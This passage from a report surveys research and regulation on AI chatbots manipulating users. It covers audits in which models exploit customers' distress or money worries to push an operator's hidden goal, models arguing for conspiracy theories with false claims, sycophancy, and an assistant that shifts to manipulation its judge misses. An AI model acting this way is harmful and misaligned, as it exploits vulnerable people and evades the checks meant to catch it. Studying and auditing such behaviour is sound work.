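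The problem also affects the 8.8% figure. The judge's results on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless replies in the experiment, about half of the 8.8% would be false alarms, and instructions to manipulate would have raised the true rate roughly sixfold instead of threefold. This is only an illustration, because the researchers validated the judge on one cue at a time, whereas a reply counts towards the 8.8% if the judge flags any of the eight cues.

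Researchers can correct such errors by having people label a random sample of the replies, measuring how far off the judge's rate is in that sample, and adjusting the overall rate by the same amount. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) applies to audits of AI. The correction gives a better estimate of how often a chatbot manipulates people, but it can't remove disagreement among the labellers.

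### Benchmarks for detectors

Some benchmarks measure how often a chatbot manipulates people. Others measure how well a model recognises manipulation in text that people have already labelled. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early example of the second kind, contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, each labelled by three students. The students agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.60).

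GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, caught 68% of the dialogues that all three students had judged manipulative, but it also flagged 312 of 899 harmless ones (35%). It tended to mistake swearing and general hostility for manipulation. About 79% of its flags were correct, mostly because more than two thirds of the dialogues in the benchmark were manipulative. If only 1% were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. That figure is too low for ordinary conversation, because the researchers had selected dialogues that looked manipulative, so even the harmless ones were hard to classify. But GPT-4 Turbo also raised many false alarms when the researchers first ran it on the film scripts to find candidates. They checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464 to be manipulative.

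Film characters also manipulate one another more theatrically than a shopping assistant would manipulate a customer. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses conversations from reality shows instead, on the grounds that films follow familiar tropes, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos, with hesitations and interruptions. These conversations are more natural, but they still show people manipulating people. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise shouting and accusations but miss a polite paragraph that leaves out the cheaper option.

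*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) pairs 401 harmful chatbot replies, written or collected by the researchers, with safe alternatives. The researchers asked six models to classify only the harmful replies, so a model that called every reply unsafe would have scored well on telling safe from unsafe. The test therefore doesn't measure false alarms, which are the main problem when manipulation is rare. The models identified physical harm most accurately (84% on average) and harm to autonomy least accurately (71%). The lower score for autonomy would be worrying, since manipulation damages autonomy, but it is based on only 56 examples.

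### The paired audit

Suppose a chatbot tells an anxious customer how many houses in her street were burgled last year. Her conversation alone can't show whether it mentioned the burglaries because she is anxious, since we would also need to know what it would have told her if she weren't. Comparing her conversation with a calmer neighbour's wouldn't help much, because the neighbour differs from her in many other ways and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

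In a paired audit, the auditor sends the same request under two profiles that differ in one attribute, repeats this many times, and compares the replies. Economists have long used this method to detect hiring discrimination that a single rejection letter would not reveal. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applications with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from American employers than equivalent ones with Black-sounding names.

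The smaller the difference in how a chatbot treats two groups, the more replies an auditor needs to detect it. If a chatbot uses a particular tactic in 20% of its replies to calm customers and 30% of its replies to anxious ones, an auditor needs about 290 replies to each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 20% and 22%, the auditor needs about 6,500 per group.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit of this kind, covering 15 models, 540 everyday decisions and 619,600 replies. For each decision, the researchers first asked the model up to 20 times which of two options it recommended, and kept only the decisions on which it was consistent. They then made the other option the operator's goal and put it in instructions hidden from the customer. In one case, an airline passenger asks whether to take a $420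 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund until the operator instructed it to promote the voucher.

Each customer message came in two versions that differed by a single sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two other language models judged whether each reply used that sentence as a reason or as pressure to take the operator's option. Sympathy didn't count, and neither did an explanation of the costs. The researchers then calculated:

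targeting = (rate for vulnerable customers with the goal − rate without it) − (rate for other customers with the goal − rate without it)

For example, suppose that without a goal, the assistant uses the customer's situation this way in 2% of replies, whether or not the customer is short of money. With the goal, it does so in 25% of replies to customers who are short of money and 15% of replies to the others. Targeting is then (25 − 2) − (15 − 2), or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second bracket removes the part of the increase that comes from the assistant selling harder to everyone.

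The table gives the results for nine open models, whose developers let anyone download them.

| Customer mentions | Told the goal (pp) | Also promised points for success (pp) | Told to hide the goal (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Money worries | 10.4 | 15.8 | 10.2 |

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries in this way. They typically offered distressed customers emotional relief, and told customers short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment. The models treated customers who had nobody to talk to no worse than others, and treated those who said they didn't understand the subject slightly better.

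This comes close to exploitation in the narrow sense, since the assistant uses a disclosed weakness to promote something it would not otherwise have recommended. But it isn't inevitable. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than their opposite, and advised one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it had been told to sell. The audit covers only single replies to invented customers, so it doesn't show whether real customers would have followed the advice.

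### What one exchange can reveal

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well an outsider could detect exploitation from a single exchange. They trained small language models to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. On test sets split evenly between the two, the best detector was right 79% of the time when it saw only the reply and 83% when it also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%, so a company that asks one of them to check another chatbot's replies may miss much of the exploitation.

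Some replies count as exploitation only because of who receives them. In one study, 4,226 replies changed category when the customer's sentence was replaced with its opposite. A detector given only the reply must perform at chance on these cases, since the same words appear once as exploitation and once as ordinary selling. The detector given both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time.

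The detectors were less reliable for vulnerable customers, where detection matters most. With the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because comforting and manipulative sentences use many of the same words. Detectors also did worse on a kind of vulnerability that was missing from their training.

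A single exchange is even weaker evidence of who is responsible, because models sometimes push an option without being instructed to. A detector was shown pairs of replies, one written with a goal that the operator had told the assistant to hide and one written without such a goal. It picked out the right one only 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the kind of model. Training the detector on several kinds of instructions, including one to hide the goal, raised the lower figure to 84%. Without that training, it did no better than chance (48%) on replies that kept to plain facts.

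A detector that reads the customer's message is also limited to what the customer has just written. If the chatbot saved a customer's anxiety to memory three months ago, it could exploit that anxiety today without either of them mentioning it.

### Auditing profiles and memory

Auditors can test the effect of a stored profile by adding or removing it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using 14 models and 3,298 messages that invited the model to agree with something doubtful. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Their automated judge, which had reference notes on whether each claim was sound, matched human judgments in about 92% of 299 test cases.

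Some of that effect may not come from tailoring. The model also agreed more after seeing a conversation with a different user, and slightly less after seeing a long analytical text. Perhaps any personal material makes a model more agreeable. Auditors can't distinguish this from tailoring if they only compare responses with and without the user's profile, so they should also test another person's profile. Studies of persuasion similarly need both mismatched and general messages for comparison.

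The same problem arises when auditors vary many things at once. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives nine models random profiles that combine age, education, Big Five traits and other attributes. Random profiles work well for testing whether having a profile matters, but they aren't designed to show which trait a model responds to.

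In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions about quitting smoking under 12 user profiles. Every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six gave fewer facts to people who claimed medical expertise than to people who claimed none. But the profiles also differed in other ways. One 40-year-old was an office manager who smoked a pack a day, and another was a lung specialist who smoked in secret, so Yousefi and colleagues don't attribute the differences to any single trait.

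Their results also show that different treatment can be reasonable. American regulators haven't approved these medicines for adolescents, so naming them less often to teenagers may be consistent with good medical practice. An audit can show that a chatbot treats people differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference benefits them. *ConMem* (2026) includes that decision in its test of chatbot memory. A judge compares replies written with and without a particular memory, decides whether the memory changed the answer, and labels the change as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky.

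The result can also depend on how the chatbot learns an attribute such as the user's age. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that users aged 35 to 54 and users over 55 got slightly different answers about personal disputes, but the difference reversed direction when the model had to infer their age from earlier chats instead of being told it. An auditor who tested only stated ages could draw the wrong conclusion about real users, most of whom never state their age.

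Auditors also find only the differences they think to test. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in 2% of its simulated users did so in response to signs of dependence and gullibility, so it might well have passed an audit that varied only age, sex and income.

### Checking what people choose

To find out whether a chatbot changes what people do, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it or who use a different version. Good advice changes choices too, so better evidence of exploitation would be that people regret the choice or try to reverse it, for example by returning a product or cancelling a subscription.

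A company could test whether its chatbot exploits users' personality profiles by switching off the chatbot's memory for a random half of its users. If anxious users bought more burglar alarms with memory on, and also returned more of them, the chatbot was probably using what it remembered to exploit their anxiety. If they bought more and kept them, the chatbot might just have helped them find something they wanted. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation to run this test, because they can't switch off the memory or see the sales records.

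### Whether people notice

Users could in principle detect some exploitation themselves. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 pairs of chatbot replies in 11 situations and asked whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive. Only one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. The table shows how many people recognised each of a selection of these patterns.

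| Dark pattern | Recognised by |
|---|---|
| Promoting particular brands | 91% |
| Needlessly long answers | 56% |
| Excessive flattery | 50% |
| Hiding where information came from | 44% |

(The paper's overall recognition rate of 83% doesn't fit its own average of about 7.5 patterns out of 11 per person, which is 68%.)

Study participants noticed exploitative replies that broke an obvious rule or got in their way, but missed those that resembled ordinary politeness. When a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, one participant found the reply "heart-warming". Participants who rated their own understanding of AI highly weren't clearly better at recognising exploitative replies.

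These rates are probably higher than in daily life. The question made participants suspicious, and they could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which real users never see. The rates also don't measure how often people would suspect an innocent reply. Someone who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will recognise every dark pattern but also reject good advice. People who talked with persuasive AIs were poor at telling which ones made false claims.

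People seem to notice appeals to their personality more easily after reflecting on it. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021), Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had people fill in a short personality questionnaire before judging whether adverts were aimed at someone like them. This improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, while reading a description of the trait didn't help. But the participants knew they were looking for targeting and which trait was involved, and a chatbot user would know neither. The experiments also measured only whether people could spot the adverts, not whether they resisted them.

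Carrella and colleagues came closer to testing resistance. In three studies, they compared political adverts matched to people's personalities with unmatched ones, with and without a pop-up warning about targeting. People found the matched adverts more persuasive, and the warnings made no meaningful difference.

If matched adverts worked only because people didn't realise someone had targeted them, the warnings should have weakened the effect. A matched advert may be more relevant, leaving little to resist, or knowing about an influence may not be enough to correct for it. A general warning can't show which explanation is right, because people still don't know what the advertiser believes about them or how the advert would otherwise have read. A stricter test would show people the version written for somebody else, then ask whether they still found their own convincing.

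## Limits through design, company rules and law

Warnings did little to protect people from targeted adverts, so most proposals place responsibility on the companies that build and run AI systems. Each limit addresses a different part of the five-premise argument. Deleting profiles, for example, makes it harder for an AI to learn what sways a person (the third premise), but it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving every user false deadlines.

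### Restricting models to accurate claims

An accuracy rule addresses the fifth premise, that the influence subverts judgment, by prohibiting false claims, which are one way to subvert it. The rule also prohibits fake signals, such as invented shortages, that exploit otherwise sensible rules of thumb.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory. An AI fact-checker scored the models' claims from 0 to 100, and those below 40 count as false.

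| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When GPT-4o argued for the theories, telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect by roughly two thirds. The instruction made little difference when GPT-4o argued against them. Belief then fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and by 12.1 and 12.9 points without it.

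About half of the reduction came from the model changing sides. In 15% of conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If the other 85% had been as persuasive as before, the average effect would have been about 8 points instead of 4.6, so the rest of the reduction came from weaker arguments. The experiments being compared recruited people separately, so some of the difference could also reflect who took part.

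The accurate version still increased belief in theories that were mostly false. A model can do this by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. An accuracy rule would stop the shopping chatbot's invented deadline but not the burglar alarm advert, which contains only true figures.

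After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people in these experiments believed the theories less than they had at the start. But a company that deceives its customers is unlikely to arrange such a correction. In the fourth experiment, the models that raised belief had little effect on whether people would post in favour of a theory, perhaps because people are more careful about what they say in public.

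It is also unlikely to ask its chatbot to be accurate. The rule protects people only if the developer trains it into the model so firmly that an operator can't override it.

### Refusing to manipulate

GPT-5.2's behavior suggests that developers can design models that resist being used for deceptive persuasion. In conversations where it was supposed to argue for the theory, and had the researchers' permission to invent evidence, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused outright another 15.6% of the time.

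Ordinary safeguards did not produce this behaviour. Standard GPT-4o argued for the theories as often as the version whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Refusal is also weak because further training can undo it, as that removal shows, and anyone can retrain an open model.

Refusal also works best when a request is plainly bad. A shop that tells its agent to sell more alarms has asked for nothing improper, but the agent may start pressuring anxious customers several turns into a conversation. With no improper instruction to refuse, the agent would have to notice its own behavior. The audit of shopping assistants suggests that models can do this but that most don't.

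### Limiting profiles and memory

Limits on memory address the third premise. A company could delete saved notes after a few weeks, let users inspect them, or block their use in any task that involves selling. The last option seems the most promising because it preserves the benefits of memory in other conversations. A chatbot could use its knowledge that someone fears failure to help them prepare for an interview, but not to sell them career coaching.

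Limits on personalisation would probably reduce average persuasion only slightly, since personalisation added 0.43 points in the largest experiment. They may do more to reduce sycophancy, which user profiles made worse in Meta's tests.

A persuader could still benefit from knowing whom to approach. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's final belief would differ depending on which side the AI argued. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of people and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Political identification, religiosity, race and age were not reliably associated with susceptibility. A chatbot could probably detect a person's trust in AI from one conversation, without a long-term record.

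*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (Skladany, 2025) proposes the more drastic limit of keeping data about human weaknesses out of training altogether. This would undermine the first three premises together, because the model would lack information about what sways people. But the adversary that steered people's choices between two squares learned to do so only from records of how people had played, not from psychology texts. A model trained without data about human weaknesses would also be worse at helping someone with a gambling problem.

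### Changing the reward signal

Changing what the training rewards would remove a chatbot's incentive to find out which users are susceptible and treat them differently.

One approach is to subtract a penalty whenever an automated judge detects flattery. In the earlier example, flattery wins approval from 90% of susceptible users and honesty from 30%, so flattering them gains 0.6 approvals per reply. The penalty removes the incentive if:

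(share of flattery caught − share of honest replies wrongly flagged) × penalty > 0.6

If the judge catches 80% of flattery and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 approvals to deter flattery. If it catches only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 4. At that level, false alarms lower the score of honest replies by an average of 0.2 approvals, which strongly discourages the model from writing anything that resembles flattery, including deserved praise.

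The model may also switch to manipulation that the judge doesn't detect, as the booking assistant did when it stopped lying about failed bookings.

A second approach is to wait before asking users what they think, since most of the extra appeal of a relationship-seeking model had faded after a month. This would make feedback slower and more expensive to collect, and nobody has shown that it prevents a model from targeting the few users who remain grateful for bad advice.

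### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that its red lines, the principles that apply to every use of the models, are unchanged from the previous edition. One of them, as worded in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), prohibits using the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

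The new edition also tells the model to consider how users might see a request if they knew the relevant facts or had thought it over, but not to treat its guess as their decision. This is close to asking whether users would endorse the result, which is the difference between helping and exploiting them.

The Model Spec's guidance on memory is less reassuring. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should use this information silently or naturally where possible. That makes sense for remembering that someone is vegetarian, but it also means that a user may have no sign that a memory of their anxiety shaped a reply. This kind of influence is objectionable under the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

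The 2025 edition went further on political persuasion, with a rule that neither developers nor users could override. The model had to refuse to write a letter that played on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it could write a persuasive speech for a general audience. In another example, a 41-year-old father asked the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The model was supposed to give him general arguments and relevant information rather than tailored persuasion, because anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

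This rule targets the fourth premise, the weakest of the five. It restricts tailored messages but allows general ones full of facts, which are probably more persuasive. The rule is easier to defend as protection against appeals to a person's insecurities, which may be wrong even when they aren't especially effective.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. A business that uses Claude can restrict what Claude does for customers but may not turn it against them, for instance through false urgency or threats. As written, these rules cover the shopping chatbot almost exactly. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy is shorter and mainly covers users' conduct, such as fraud or impersonation.

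Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the month after the constitution, yet it argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations where Costello and colleagues told it to. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI has since introduced its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The results would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat the tests with the long conversations and hidden sales goals that operators use.

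### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

The three companies also have safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. They have treated persuasion differently. OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to the Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's 2024 framework described persuasion as too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

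Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, the model it used in its own manipulation experiments, had not reached that threshold.

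A high threshold is reasonable for deciding whether to release a model, but it gives little protection against ordinary exploitation. A shopping agent that costs each anxious customer €50 would fall far below it.

### Adverts in chatbots

OpenAI confirmed in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* reports that free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan would see the adverts, which would be labelled and separate from the answers, and that advertisers would not influence the answers. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and to let users turn off personalisation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of adverts. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts, although not in the EU or the UK.

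Separating adverts from answers keeps the chatbot itself from selling products, but the choice of advert can still exploit what someone has written. A person who tells a chatbot that she can't sleep for fear of burglars might see a clearly labelled advert for a burglar alarm. The advertiser wouldn't need to know anything about her, because the chatbot company would match the advert to her conversation. Users also have to take the promise to keep adverts out of answers largely on trust, since checking it requires comparing answers with and without a sponsor.

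### The EU's ban, element by element

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and carry fines of up to 7% of a company's global turnover, according to Evans and Nance in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines two days later. Freshfields, a law firm, points out that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

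A shop's AI agent might infer from a customer's messages that she is anxious, tell her that burglaries are rising and invent a deadline for buying a €300 alarm. Article 5(1)(a) applies to this case only if every element in the table is present.

| Element | The shopping agent |
|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Yes for the invented deadline; arguable if it only selects alarming facts |
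| Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | Yes, if anxious customers buy noticeably more because of it |
| It appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Probably, since she can't tell that the deadline is false |
| It leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Hard to show for any one customer |
| It causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Doubtful for one €300 purchase |

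Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even when there is no intention to manipulate. It therefore covers the shop even if its agent discovered false deadlines by trial and error, and nobody has to decide whether a machine can intend anything.

The guidelines allow ordinary selling. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences as an example of lawful persuasion. When assessing harm, regulators should consider its severity, scale, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The agent's customer can return the alarm, which counts in the shop's favour, but it counts against the shop if the agent treats thousands of anxious people the same way.

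Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, even if it uses no manipulative or deceptive technique. It comes closest to countering the second premise, because it concerns differences in what people can resist. But the vulnerability must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An anxious temperament doesn't qualify, although a long-term anxiety disorder might count as a disability.

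The ban therefore probably covers only some of the behaviour in the shopping audit. An agent that uses a customer's poverty to sell her a voucher may be exploiting her economic situation, which is a listed vulnerability, but her distress after a break-up probably isn't one. In either case, the ban applies only if the harm is significant.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

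OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, about three months after it dropped persuasion from its own framework. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. But like the companies' frameworks, the code addresses harm to whole societies, and it places no duties on the shop that deploys a model.

### Profiling for adverts and politics

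European data law addresses the third premise more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing, and tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data revealing such information indirectly is also sensitive. A system that infers an anxiety disorder from someone's messages is therefore probably processing health data. It is less clear whether a neuroticism score counts as sensitive, and an extraversion score almost certainly does not.

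The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiles that use sensitive data, and from showing minors any adverts based on profiling. But it defines a platform as a service that distributes its users' content to the public, as a social network or marketplace does. A chatbot that talks privately with each user may fall outside that definition.

The rules are strictest for politics. Since October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political adverts in the EU must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent for that purpose. Profiling with sensitive data is forbidden even with consent. Google and Meta responded by ending all their political advertising in the EU, including adverts that weren't targeted.

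### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. An invented deadline is a standard example of deception, whether a person or an AI writes it. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, so a company can't defend a pitch designed for anxious people by arguing that it wouldn't mislead the average customer. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

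The FTC has used its powers against dark patterns. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. That month, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children.

State laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and suicide prevention. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users every three hours that they aren't talking with a person and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors, and lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft of California's law also restricted unpredictable rewards that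 keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

Telling people that they are talking to AI does little to weaken its persuasion. AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised it as AI, and many users of companion apps already know they are talking to AI. The restriction that California dropped would have come closer to addressing the tactics that keep users in a conversation.

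### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone further in regulating emotional attachment to AI. Under its Interim Measures on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July 2026, providers must not pander excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, or emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rule against excessive pandering in effect bans extreme sycophancy, without requiring proof of significant harm.

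Providers must also let people leave promptly and not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. This rule seems to cover companion apps that try to prolong the conversation when a user says goodbye. A regulator could enforce it by reading what the app writes after a goodbye, without deciding whether the reply was manipulative.

Other articles address the third premise. Users must be able to delete their chat histories, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations. If someone shows signs of addiction, the app must remind them that they are talking with an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, tell them how long they have been using it.

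China's rules would not cover the shopping agent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the draft released in late 2025 covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots, but the final version excludes services without continuing emotional interaction, including customer service. The fines are small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can order a provider to stop offering the service. The rules are too recent for good evidence on whether companion chatbots have changed.

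### Is significant harm too hard to prove?

Critics of the EU's approach can argue that exploitation usually causes small losses to many people, and that nobody can prove which losses it caused. Suppose that 10% of anxious customers would buy the €300 alarm anyway, and 12% buy it under pressure. Among 1,000 such customers, the pressure produces 20 of the 120 sales. The chance that any one buyer bought because of the pressure is therefore one in six, so no buyer could show that it probably caused her purchase.

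Looking at customers as a group solves part of this problem. A randomised comparison could establish the 20 extra sales even though it can't identify the buyers, and the shop may have run one when choosing its sales tactics. The AI Act covers harm that is "reasonably likely" and harm to groups, and the guidelines take scale and cumulative effects into account. With a million such customers, the extra sales would come to €6 million. It is uncertain whether a court would add up small losses in this way. American regulators have long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

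Regulators can also ban specific tactics. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is a better tool against invented deadlines than the AI Act. It prohibits falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time, and nobody has to show that a customer was anxious or lost money. The directive also protects people who are vulnerable because of "credulity", which is much closer to psychological susceptibility than anything in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

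A list of banned tactics can't deal with a true statement chosen because it will frighten a particular person. Someone still has to judge whether the fear was out of proportion and how much harm it did.

### Would broad bans catch helpful tailoring?

The opposite objection is that strict rules would prevent AI from helping people in the way that suits them. In the experiments reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people explained a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A ban on all personalised attempts to change people's minds would forbid such conversations.

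In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots capable of certain harms, including putting validating users ahead of accuracy. He argued that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

One reply is that a rule can distinguish what someone has just said from what a system has stored or inferred about them. In the conspiracy experiments, the AI needed no trait scores because people supplied the evidence they wanted it to address. A limit on using inferred traits to sell things would not affect such conversations. It would prevent some useful advice, but probably not much, given how little profiles have added to persuasion so far.

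Another response is to favor limits that weaken misleading persuasion more than honest persuasion. The accuracy instruction did this for GPT-4o, but few of the other limits have passed a comparable test. Researchers could test a memory limit by measuring how it affects good advice as well as sales pressure.
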